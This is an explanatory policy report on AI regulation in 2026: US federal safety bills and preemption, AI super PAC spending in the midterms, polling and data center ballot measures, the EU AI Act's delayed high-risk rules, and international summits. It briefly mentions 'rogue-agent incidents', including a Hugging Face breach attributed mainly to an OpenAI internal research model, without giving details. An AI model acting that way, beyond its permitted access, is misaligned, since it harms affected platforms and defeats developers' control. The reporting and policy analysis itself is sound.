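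In November the leading House proposals moved toward letting states keep stronger laws. Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to allow this, though Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. On November 19 Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, outlined the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy said it would leave room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. The three published a full draft on December 2, and Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act a day later.

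| Bill | Main duties | Regulator | Sanctions and blocking power | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Published safety plan, incident reports, audits every six months | Licensed auditors; state attorneys general could help enforce | Fines of up to $1 million a day | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act (November revision) | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | New Commerce Department regulator | Government can block dangerous models | July version overrode some laws; revision sets a floor |
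| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Government safety standards, testing before internal or public use, liability for models' unintended actions | New Commerce Department regulator, with evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary can block releases and issue emergency orders | Floor |
| MONITOR Act (December) | Independent evaluation and a license | New Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval | Floor |
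| Sanders–Casar ban (September) | No superintelligence; a pause in advanced development | New federal agency | Prohibition, with up to 20 years in prison | States could not permit what it bans |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three newest bills. It is the only one that deals directly with AI that improves itself. It would let CAISI, the federal testing center, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues' main criticism is that most of its provisions wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

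This delay makes the choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling more urgent. Under a floor, California's and Illinois's laws would still apply during the 18 months. A ceiling that took effect on signing would leave developers with hardly any legal duties until the federal ones began. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty until an equally strict federal duty was in force, much as the three states already do for incident reports.

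The Clean Air Act offers another compromise. It generally forbids states to set their own emissions standards for new cars, but lets California apply for permission to set stricter ones, which other states may then copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two standards instead of 50. A similar AI law would address most of the objection to a patchwork of state laws, but it would give California even more influence over people who don't live there.

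All of these bills expire when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will have at least 56 Senate seats, up to four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster and up to 11 short of the 67 needed to override a veto. Maloy, a Republican, supports a federal floor, but other Republicans may insist on overriding state laws in exchange for their votes. Democrats would then have to decide how strict a federal law must be to justify giving up California's.

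## Did campaign money and voters reward the opponents of regulation?

Opponents of AI regulation entered the 2026 elections with about $100 million to discourage politicians from supporting strict rules, but they achieved little. Alex Bores, the candidate they spent most to defeat, lost his primary to another supporter of AI safety rules, and the general election candidate they spent most to support also lost. Voters told pollsters they wanted AI regulated, but most chose candidates based on other issues.

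### How the AI super PACs work

In 2026 a person could give a candidate for Congress no more than $3,500 per election. A super PAC can take any amount from a person or company and spend it on ads for or against that candidate, if it doesn't coordinate with a campaign. It must report its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but some of its money may come through nonprofits that don't have to name their donors.

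Leading the Future, the largest network opposing strict AI rules, copied a cryptocurrency super PAC called Fairshake. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Fairshake built up a huge fund, punished candidates who wanted to regulate the industry and rewarded allies in both parties. Leading the Future, which has a separate arm for each party, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. The network wants light regulation under one set of national rules that overrides state laws.

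Its ads often didn't mention AI. The Democratic arm attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software immigration agents use, although Bores said he had quit because of that work. In a Texas primary, the Republican arm promoted Chris Gober as a supporter of President Trump. Ads like these can help or hurt a candidate without changing anyone's mind about AI, so even a victory for the group would not show that voters disliked safety rules.

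Meta set up its own political committees focused on state legislatures, which were passing most of the country's AI laws. One worked in California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, in other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta had committed $65 million to this effort. Counts of spending on congressional races exclude this money.

On the other side, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, founded Public First a few months after Leading the Future was founded. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. That condition has limited effect, because the gift can pay for the nonprofit's other work and free other donors' money for campaigns.

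AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan. That figure includes both networks, so it greatly overstates what opponents of regulation spent. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future had spent $28.4 million by mid-October.

Companies also lobby officials directly, and must report their federal lobbying spending to Congress every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million, up from $1.76 million and $720,000 in 2024. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so Meta's includes privacy and children's online safety, and Anthropic's includes lobbying in favor of AI rules as well as lobbying over their details.

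### Alex Bores and New York's 12th District

Bores, a state assemblymember and co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future chose him as its first target. News reports gave very different sums for the money spent on the race because they counted different things:

| What the figure counts | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
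| Leading the Future's spending against Bores | $8.1–8.2 million | Stan; Hashim and Irwin |
| Public First's spending for Bores | About $15 million | Stan |
| Both networks' spending for and against Bores | $21.3 million | Sledge |

The first two figures add up to about $23 million, nearly $2 million more than Sledge's total. The sources may have counted different committees or stopped counting on different dates. Subtracting Leading the Future's share from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Bores. On either count, his AI-funded supporters spent at least one and a half times as much as his AI-funded opponents.

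Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had the support of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, and had endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies by October. Leading the Future had kept a prominent critic out of Congress without getting a nominee who shared its views. The group did not celebrate the day after the vote, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

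The attack could still have worked if it frightened other legislators. A state senator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill might remember the $8 million but not why Bores lost. But that same week, Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate after months of attacking AI super PACs.

### A retreat before November

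By autumn, Brockman had withdrawn his $25 million donation to Leading the Future, and Conway regretted his, according to a spokesman. The group reported no new donations for the third quarter. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reports.

The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, more than 40% of it on the Bores race. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored an AI kill switch bill.

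The main candidate it backed in a competitive race was Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of AI spending for her range from nearly $4.1 million to $4.8 million. She lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

Many reports combined AI money with crypto money, which makes the AI industry's losses look much larger. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the two industries' super PACs lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called, spending $74.7 million on the losing side. But $64 million of that was crypto money spent in Ohio against the Democrat Sherrod Brown. The table uses White's figures for AI money alone.

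| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
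| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Guardrails Alliance campaigns for stronger AI rules, and White describes Alliance for a Better Future as a conservative AI group. The results follow party much more closely than views on AI. Marques, backed by Public First's money, and Graham, backed by Leading the Future's, both lost. Rogers lost after calling for slower AI development, so his defeat doesn't suggest that voters opposed deregulation.

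### What a win rate can hide

A super PAC that wants to look powerful can give modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) examined Fairshake's claim to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's slightly different count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Those 74 candidates would probably have won anyway. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money in safe seats, so its overall win rate would be an equally poor measure of its influence.

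Donations to candidates in safe seats can still buy goodwill. A member of Congress who didn't need the money to win may take the donor's call, and that access wouldn't show up in election results.

Results in close races don't show what the money did either, because super PACs often spend most when their candidate is in trouble. To get around this problem, the economist Steven Levitt studied House races in 1994 in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once, so their appeal stayed roughly the same while their budgets changed. He found that spending had very little effect. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman estimated from 49 field experiments that ads and other campaign contact persuaded almost nobody in general elections, though they found effects in some primaries, where voters can't simply choose by party. If so, the $8 million against Bores was more likely to affect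 the result than the $4 million or more for Graham, but Bores's better-funded supporters had the same advantage.

### Do voters want AI rules?

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on competition with China, surveyed 3,128 adults in spring 2025. They asked people to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, and 9% chose faster development.

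Most voters also wanted states to have a role in regulating AI. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* cites a survey from May 2025, the month House Republicans proposed the moratorium on state laws. More than 70% of the likely voters surveyed favored a role for both state and federal regulators. In a December 2025 poll by Navigator Research, a progressive group, support for more AI regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points.

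Trump and Harris voters are also equally likely to think catastrophe is almost certain. Hashim and colleagues cite September 2026 polls in which 60% of the electorate, and 65% of swing voters, thought AI executives were "telling the truth about real dangers". Four in five expected AI to cause mass unemployment. A majority would also accept China getting ahead for the sake of safety.

These large majorities show support for regulation in general more clearly than for any particular bill, and the pollsters described the costs only vaguely. Support for slower development might fall if pollsters mentioned a two-year wait for a new cancer drug, or rise if they first described the attack on Hugging Face.

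Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group, 38% of voters trusted Democrats more on AI and 37% trusted Republicans more.

### The data center votes

Public opinion turned against data centers, the buildings full of chips that train and run AI models, unusually fast. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* gives these results for building them across the United States:

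| Survey date | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 65% | 14% |
| December 2025 | 45% | 42% |
| April 2026 | 36% | 53% |

Democrats objected to nearby data centers more than Republicans did. In a July 2026 poll by Politico and Public First, a British polling firm unrelated to the super PAC network, 53% of Harris voters and 33% of Trump voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers*.

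In May, Napolitan News (2026) reported that 49% of voters favored a data center in their community and 40% did not, after pollsters explained what a data center does. Shortly before the election, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) cited another poll in which 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. Part of the gap probably comes from the explanation, though opinion may also have hardened over the summer.

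On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, and the side opposing development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticized data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped builders, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The opposition's one loss was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement, though Reason magazine counted two losses. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Some of its towns banned all data centers, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts of power, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*.

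A 40-to-1 record exaggerates national feeling, because votes on data centers usually happen in towns where residents are already angry. It is also poor evidence of how voters feel about AI safety rules. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. In polling described in the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, people's expectations about quality of life in their community mattered most. Requiring companies to test models for dangerous abilities wouldn't address these concerns, and someone could vote to keep a data center out of town without having an opinion on whether its owner should publish a safety plan.

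Candidates still noticed the anger over data centers. Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had all campaigned hard against them, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Texas governor Greg Abbott, a Republican who lost, and Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat who won, had also become more skeptical of data centers as the election approached.

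### How many votes did AI move?

Estimates of how much AI mattered to voters vary widely. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) cites exit polls in which AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a Newsweek webinar that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

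Both results can be right because the pollsters asked different questions. A voter who considered the cost of living, health care and data centers all major factors would count toward the exit poll's majority, but might name the cost of living rather than AI when asked for a single issue. The exit poll therefore shows that many people cared about data centers, but not that the issue changed their vote. Because the figure is specifically about data centers, it also doesn't measure support for safety rules.

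Most Republicans in the CBS poll opposed a new data center in their area but still voted Republican. Other issues offer a simpler explanation for the Democrats' victory. In a national survey of about 79,500 voters, 44% said they cast their House ballot to express opposition to Trump, and roughly a third called the Iran war crucial to their vote (Mesa, 2026, *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts*).

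The environmental group Climate Power said a poll it released showed Democrats with a 21-point advantage on data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Yet Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) acknowledges that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. The libertarian magazine suggests that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so Democrats had little to gain by attacking them. Campaigns might also have chosen that message in districts where they were already struggling.

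Reason accepts that voters punished Trump and his party partly for supporting data centers, but it calls the backlash a "moral panic" and defends the benefits of building. Other opponents of regulation can reasonably deny that the election was a verdict on AI. Few people based their vote on it, the ballot measures were about data center buildings, and Public First lost the race in which it spent the most. On that reading, the new Congress has no mandate for strict safety rules, because voters elected its majority for other reasons.

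That is a fair account of why Democrats won, but it doesn't show that deregulation is popular. In Buchanan's own research, voters asked which industries Democrats should crack down on put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. Politicians who oppose AI rules may be safe while voters care more about prices and wars, but they would be at greater risk if an AI accident became the main issue in a campaign.

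## Why did the European Union delay and narrow its AI rules?

The European Union postponed parts of its AI Act while the US Congress was still debating whether to pass an AI safety law. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026, six days before the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI were due to begin, an amendment delayed them by 16 months. The EU's main stated reason was that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. The amendment kept the safety duties for developers of the most powerful models, and officials began enforcing those duties on August 2.

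### What the AI Act requires

The Act mostly regulates AI according to its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases.

AI can count as high-risk because of its use, for instance if it sorts job applications, grades exams or decides who gets a loan. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety part of a product that already needs an independent safety check, such as a surgical robot. Providers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and show that the system complies before they sell it. Lighter transparency duties require companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. The rules add no duties for most other software, such as spam filters.

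The AI Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines apply it to models that can generate language and were trained with more than 10^23 operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. That is a hundredth of the threshold at which the Act presumes "systemic risk". Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of systemic-risk models have extra testing and reporting duties. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says these duties address dangers including biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

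Under the AI Act, a large company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice. For most other violations, including those by model developers, the limit is €15 million or 3%. A developer with €100 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €3 billion, while California's frontier AI law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

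### The fight over general-purpose models

The chapter on general-purpose models nearly failed in November 2023, weeks before the final negotiations, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these models. They proposed that developers publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities and limits, under codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. They wanted the law to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology, as Andrew Ng also does.

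Two startups had pressed for this. Mistral, founded in Paris that April, had the help of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and owned shares in it. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had just announced about $500 million in funding. The French and German governments hoped for a European rival to OpenAI and feared that heavy obligations would stop one from growing.

Supporters of the rules replied that somebody would have to do the safety work anyway. A small firm that builds medical software on another company's model can't inspect or retrain that model, so exempting the model's developer would leave the safety work to a business less able to do it.

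In December 2023, negotiators agreed on a compromise that put light duties on all developers of general-purpose models and heavy ones only on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Mistral's published models were then far below that threshold. In February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also invested in it. The deal angered some members of the European Parliament, who had heard that lighter rules would help Europe become independent of American technology companies.

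### Competitiveness and the liability directive

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank, gave opponents of regulation their most influential argument in September 2024. In a report on EU competitiveness that the Commission requested, he attributed much of Europe's productivity gap with the United States to technology. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He argued that such rules hurt young companies most, because these companies must satisfy authorities in several countries before they can afford the lawyers. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

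Draghi's report is weaker evidence against the AI Act in particular. He also blamed scarce venture capital, markets divided by national borders, and electricity prices two to three times those in the United States. Most of the Act didn't yet apply when he wrote the report, so it can't have caused the gap he described.

The Commission first dropped a related proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. Opponents of testing and licensing often recommend liability rules of this kind instead.

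People harmed by AI will still have some recourse under a revised directive on defective products, which covers software sold from December 9, 2026. It allows claims for death, injury or damaged property without proof of negligence, but not for a loan refused by a biased program.

### The Code of Practice

The Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so in July 2025 the Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice with more specific steps. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to systemic-risk models. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, while California ordinarily allows 15 days.

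Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic also signed, as did Mistral and Aleph Alpha, the startups that had resisted binding rules in 2023. According to TechInformed, Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach". TechInformed found no Chinese companies on the list.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews). He had a point about the code's scope. For example, the Act requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models, while the code generally calls for independent evaluators as well. But a voluntary code can go further than the law, and a company that doesn't sign it can comply with the Act in another way. Meta still has to obey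 the Act, and the Commission said that companies that didn't sign could expect more scrutiny.

### Missing standards and "stop the clock"

Kaplan also pointed to a "Stop the Clock" petition from 40 large businesses, according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. The signers, who included the heads of Airbus, Mistral and the chip equipment maker ASML, asked in July 2025 for a two-year pause. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that there would be no pause or grace period. Four months later, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules.

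The businesses' best argument was about the lack of technical standards. For instance, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate and robust but doesn't specify how to measure either. Standards fill in these details, and a company that follows an official one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. Without standards, a small software firm, or a consultant it hires, has to guess what regulators will accept.

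In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, more than two months after the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

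The lack of standards is a better reason for a delay than for a permanent exemption. It also can't explain why some companies wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, since the Code of Practice already described how developers could comply with those duties.

### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration attacked European digital rules throughout 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the Paris AI summit. Trump threatened tariffs that month, and in August he also threatened to limit chip exports to countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the EU could get lower steel and aluminum tariffs if it changed its digital rules. In December, the administration barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the United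 States over his part in regulating social media.

Most of these threats concerned digital taxes or the EU's laws on competition and online content, but the administration also opposed the Code of Practice. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

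The EU delayed rules that worried European manufacturers, banks and software firms, but kept the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mainly on American companies. It would probably have relaxed those duties if American pressure had been decisive, so the choice fits lobbying by European industry better than a concession to Trump. American pressure may still make the Commission more hesitant to fine an American company, but that would be much harder to detect.

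### The Digital Omnibus

The Commission proposed the changes on November 19, 2025, in a bill called the Digital Omnibus on AI. A separate bill to amend privacy, cybersecurity and data laws was still pending in July 2026, according to Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

The Commission proposed that the high-risk rules start some months after it confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, made those deadlines the fixed start dates instead. This gave companies more certainty. It also removed an incentive to stall, because companies' own experts help write the standards, and working slowly would have delayed the rules.

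The two institutions disagreed more about AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Parliament wanted to leave more of these products to the existing laws. The dispute delayed a deal that negotiators had expected in late April (Mondaq, 2026). They eventually agreed to remove only machinery from the Act's direct application. Parliament approved the text on June 16 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The text took effect on July 27.

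The table's dates come from the final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rule | Original start | Start after the amendment | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight original prohibitions | February 2, 2025 | Unchanged | In force; enforcement began August 2, 2026 |
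| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 | In force |
| General-purpose models, including systemic-risk duties | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged | In force; enforcement began August 2, 2026 |
| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged | In force |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-made content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 | In force |
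| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Not yet in force |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Not yet in force |

The one large exception to the duties on general-purpose models gives developers until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025, including Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, into compliance.

### Has enforcement begun?

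The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents from developers, examine their models, order them to reduce risks and fine them, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but gives the date as September 1.

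The rogue-agent incidents soon tested the office. Brando Benifei, who had helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported. On September 11 Regnier told journalists that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

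A gap in the Act could limit what the office can do about such incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research before release, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an internal research model. OpenAI could argue that the duties didn't cover it, though the Commission could answer that developers of systemic-risk models must manage risks during development too. No court has settled the question.

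National governments, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are further behind. Yicai cites a European Parliament briefing that found only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission of their official contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

### Is this deregulation?

The word "deregulation" fits the omnibus's changes to the high-risk rules much better than its treatment of frontier models.

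Several changes directly reduce protection. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. They only have to take measures to support that understanding. A provider that considers its system exempt from the high-risk rules must still register it, but no longer has to publish a summary of its reasons. Authorities can ask for the full assessment, but a rejected job applicant, for example, can't easily find out why the provider considered its hiring software exempt.

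The amendment also lowers the maximum fine for many companies with up to 749 employees. A company with €100 million in revenue could previously have been fined up to €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules. The maximum is now 3% of its revenue, or €3 million.

The effect of other changes depends on how officials and companies apply them. By August 2028, the Commission must write AI requirements for machinery that give protection consistent with the Act's. If it does, workers near an AI-controlled press should lose little protection. The amendment also exempts AI that only adds convenience or improves a product's performance, unless a failure would endanger health or safety. This exemption is sensible if companies classify their products honestly.

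Even the delay will have some permanent effects. The high-risk rules don't apply to a system that was on the market before they started, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that first sells a hiring program in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version without ever complying with the rules. Under the original dates, only programs launched before August 2026 would have been exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

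Other parts of the omnibus made the law stricter. It added the ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes, and it gave the AI Office the power to inspect premises and impose daily penalties when it supervises products that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The omnibus didn't change the articles that set the duties for systemic-risk models, so it did very little to weaken protections against AI-made weapons or loss of control, but it delayed protections against unfair hiring software by at least 16 months.

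### Objections from both sides

In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions condemned the Commission's wider plans, including the changes to privacy law, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in EU history. On the AI Act, they worried that people would still face automated decisions about jobs, loans and benefits without the promised safeguards. Commission officials replied that they were simplifying the rules, not deregulating. The final text likewise says that the changes don't reduce protection. The lack of standards and national regulators is a fair reason for some delay, but it doesn't explain the weaker training duty or the missing summaries.

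A year later, other critics worried more about enforcement. Uuk describes an open letter from three groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, a prominent computer scientist. The signatories pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, by imposing fines or removing models from the market.

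Critics who find the Act too burdensome were also disappointed. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Most of the high-risk requirements will take effect unchanged in December 2027. The standards bodies had published only one of the standards by October 2026, and if the rest are late again, companies will be able to ask for another delay on the same grounds.

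## How have other governments chosen between light and strict rules?

Few governments outside the European Union have copied its AI Act. South Korea has a binding AI law and Brazil's Senate has passed a bill, but Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and India have relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary cooperation. Some of them planned stricter rules in 2023 or 2024 and then dropped or postponed them. The international AI summits changed in a similar way over the same years.

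### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Leading developers agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Britain and the United States announced safety institutes to run the tests. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. No law enforced these promises, but they covered the same dangers as the later frontier AI laws in California and New York.

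France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. Safety became one topic among many, and President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to promote €109 billion of investment in French AI. US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off" and that restrictions would unfairly benefit incumbents. He credited America's "open regulatory environment" with attracting huge investment, and warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.

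Vance criticized the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online content, and its GDPR, which he said left small firms with endless legal costs. The studies of the GDPR partly support him on that law, but they are weak evidence for his warning about AI safety rules. American investment also has other causes, such as plentiful venture capital.

Opponents of precautionary rules were delighted with Vance's speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it as a "full-throated rejection" of European-style regulation, and Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called it a "much-needed paradigm shift". Macron responded in his closing address, after Vance had left. DW reported that Macron also wanted to cut red tape but said people would not trust AI without regulation.

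More than 60 nations signed the Paris AI summit's declaration, according to the Associated Press (2025), but the United States and Britain refused. The Trump administration didn't immediately explain why. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, mentions wide speculation that the administration disliked the text's language on diversity and inclusion. The British government said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided harder questions about national security. Downing Street added that the text did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). If these accounts are right, Britain thought the text was too weak on security, while the American objection had little to do with safety.

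British critics questioned the government's refusal to sign the declaration. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2025) said the refusal undermined Britain's credibility. Twycross (2025), a government minister, repeated the official reasons in a letter that July and noted that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

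The complaint about practical clarity looks weaker after the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, because Britain signed the summit's declaration even though *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) found no concrete commitments in it. India had named the meeting the AI Impact Summit, and the declaration's preamble (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) is about sharing AI's benefits with all of humanity. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) put the investment announced there at $200 billion.

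The United States and China signed too. The first count was 86 countries and two international organizations, which ThePrint (2026) reported as 88 countries. About three times as many countries signed as at Bletchley, though Britain had deliberately kept its guest list short. A government can also sign such a text without changing its policy. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that the administration rejected global governance of AI.

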